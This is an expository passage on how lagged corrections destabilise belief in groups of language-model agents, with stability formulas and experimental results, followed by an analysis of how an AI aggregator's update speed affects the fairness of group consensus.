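*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to groups of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Some agents in these groups may check the others' claims, but a claim may have changed by the time its correction arrives.

If an agent's error is $e(t)$ and each correction removes a share $b$ of the error from $\tau$ periods ago, then

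$$e(t+1)=e(t)-b\,e(t-\tau).$$

Suppose the error starts at 10, the lag is two and $b=1$, so each correction is the full size of the old error. The error then goes to 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40. The first correction was enough, but two more were already on their way. The error shrinks to zero only if $b$ is positive and below

$$2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\tau+2}.$$

This limit is 2 without a lag, 1 with a lag of one, 0.618 with a lag of two and 0.285 with a lag of five.

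In Itkin's full model, agents also adjust to their neighbours, and some agents always know the truth. If neighbours' messages are as late as the corrections and agents compare equally old beliefs, the limit applies to the combined strength of both adjustments. If only the corrections are late, the limit can be higher. With a lag of two, it rises from 0.618 to 0.78 if contact with others removes at least half of every pattern of error per period, without overshooting.

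Faulty agents who keep pushing false claims leave the group with a permanent error even when beliefs are stable. Stronger correction makes this error smaller. The lag does not affect the size of the error, but it limits how strong the correction can safely be.

A simulation with ten agents and a correction that levels off for large errors supports the formula. For lags of one, two and three, lasting swings began within 2% of the predicted limit, and the simulation could not locate their onset more precisely.

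The evidence from language models is weaker. In one experiment, groups of agents estimated eight numerical quantities. A separate program knew the answers and told each agent how to change its estimate, based on the agent's error either in the current round or five rounds earlier. Each correction was half the error, well above the limit of 0.285 for a lag of five. Estimates from Qwen3.6-35B varied almost five times as much with the lag as without it. Across six models, between 58% and 100% of runs with the lag went clearly both above and below the truth, compared with at most 4% of runs without it. The increase in variation was statistically significant for five of the six models.

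This experiment imposed the correction rule that causes the swings. It shows that language models can follow such a rule closely enough to reproduce its instability, but it doesn't show that they use one when they check facts normally.

A second experiment came closer to normal fact-checking. Three agents answered 400 factual questions while four fixed participants kept giving wrong answers. A verifier, another copy of the same model, commented on either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier. Agents often declined to answer, and because the missing answers could have been right or wrong, the experiment could not establish whether the lag made errors vary more or less. The share of correct answers was slightly higher with the lag on both sets of questions (61.2% against 59.8%, and 79.1% against 78.1%), but these differences could be due to chance.

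The summary of the first version of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* claimed that factual answering stabilises the group because an agent that reaches the truth stays there. The revised version, from September 2026, limits this claim to cases in which nothing keeps pushing agents away from the truth. It gives an example in which errors can never be negative but still repeat the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 for ever, because a constant push towards error combines with late corrections.

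### An aggregator that updates too quickly

Delay is not always harmful. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, examine an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer, which then influences the beliefs it learns from next. Each person receives one equally good signal at the start and none afterwards, so the ideal outcome is the plain average of all signals. People then average their neighbours' beliefs as in DeGroot's model, but also give some weight to the system's output $a(t)$, which follows

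$$a(t+1)=\varphi\,a(t)+(1-\varphi)\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(t).$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is person $i$'s belief and $\alpha_i$ is that person's share in the training data. The system's first output is based on people's original signals. When $\varphi$ is large, later outputs change slowly.

In one example, the majority group is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to have a link to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. The majority's signals should have 67% of the weight in the final consensus. Without the AI system they have 78%, because minority members give 17% of their weight to the majority, while majority members give only 5% of theirs to the minority.

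Suppose the training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. If everyone gives the system a weight of 20%, it improves the outcome whether it is fast or slow. A fast system, which keeps 10% of its previous output each period, lowers the majority's weight to 72%, and a slow one, which keeps 99%, lowers it to 67%. If the majority instead gives the system a weight of 5% and the minority gives it 90%, the fast system raises the majority's weight to 85%, which is worse than having no system. With the slow system, the majority's weight is 68%.

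The fast system does harm in the second case because the majority hardly listens to it, while the minority adopts an output that increasingly reflects the majority's beliefs. The slow system mostly repeats its first output, which it formed before people's contacts distorted their beliefs. As $\varphi$ approaches one, the formula of Acemoglu and colleagues gives each original signal the same weight as in the training data, regardless of who listens to whom.

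A designer may not know how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask which training weights improve the outcome for a whole range of levels of segregation and every pattern of reliance. For two-group societies with fairly strong segregation, they prove that a designer has a range of such weights to choose from when $\varphi$ is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the set of such weights has measure zero, so at most isolated values could work.

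A slow system still needs suitable training data. If both groups rely on the system equally and the majority is twice as large, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always worsens the outcome. Giving the minority extra weight can help when segregation is moderate, but can do harm when it is low or high.

Using a separate system for each topic is safer than using one for all topics. In a version of the model with two topics, each group has first-hand knowledge of one. If each system learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does, learning improves on both topics at any speed. Replacing the two systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

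The slowness that helps here differs from a lag on a link. A lagged message contains its sender's belief from one earlier time, while the slow system's output arrives on schedule but blends beliefs from all earlier periods, with a large weight on the first ones. That weighting helps because all the evidence arrives at the start, so later beliefs contain no new facts.

If people kept receiving new signals about a fixed state, the same slowness would reduce how fast they learn. Suppose everyone is equally well informed, uses geometric averaging and gives the system a weight of 20%. The system then acts like an agent with no evidence of its own. If it keeps 10% of its previous output each period, people learn at 82% of the speed they would reach without it. If it keeps 99%, they learn at about 5% of that speed.
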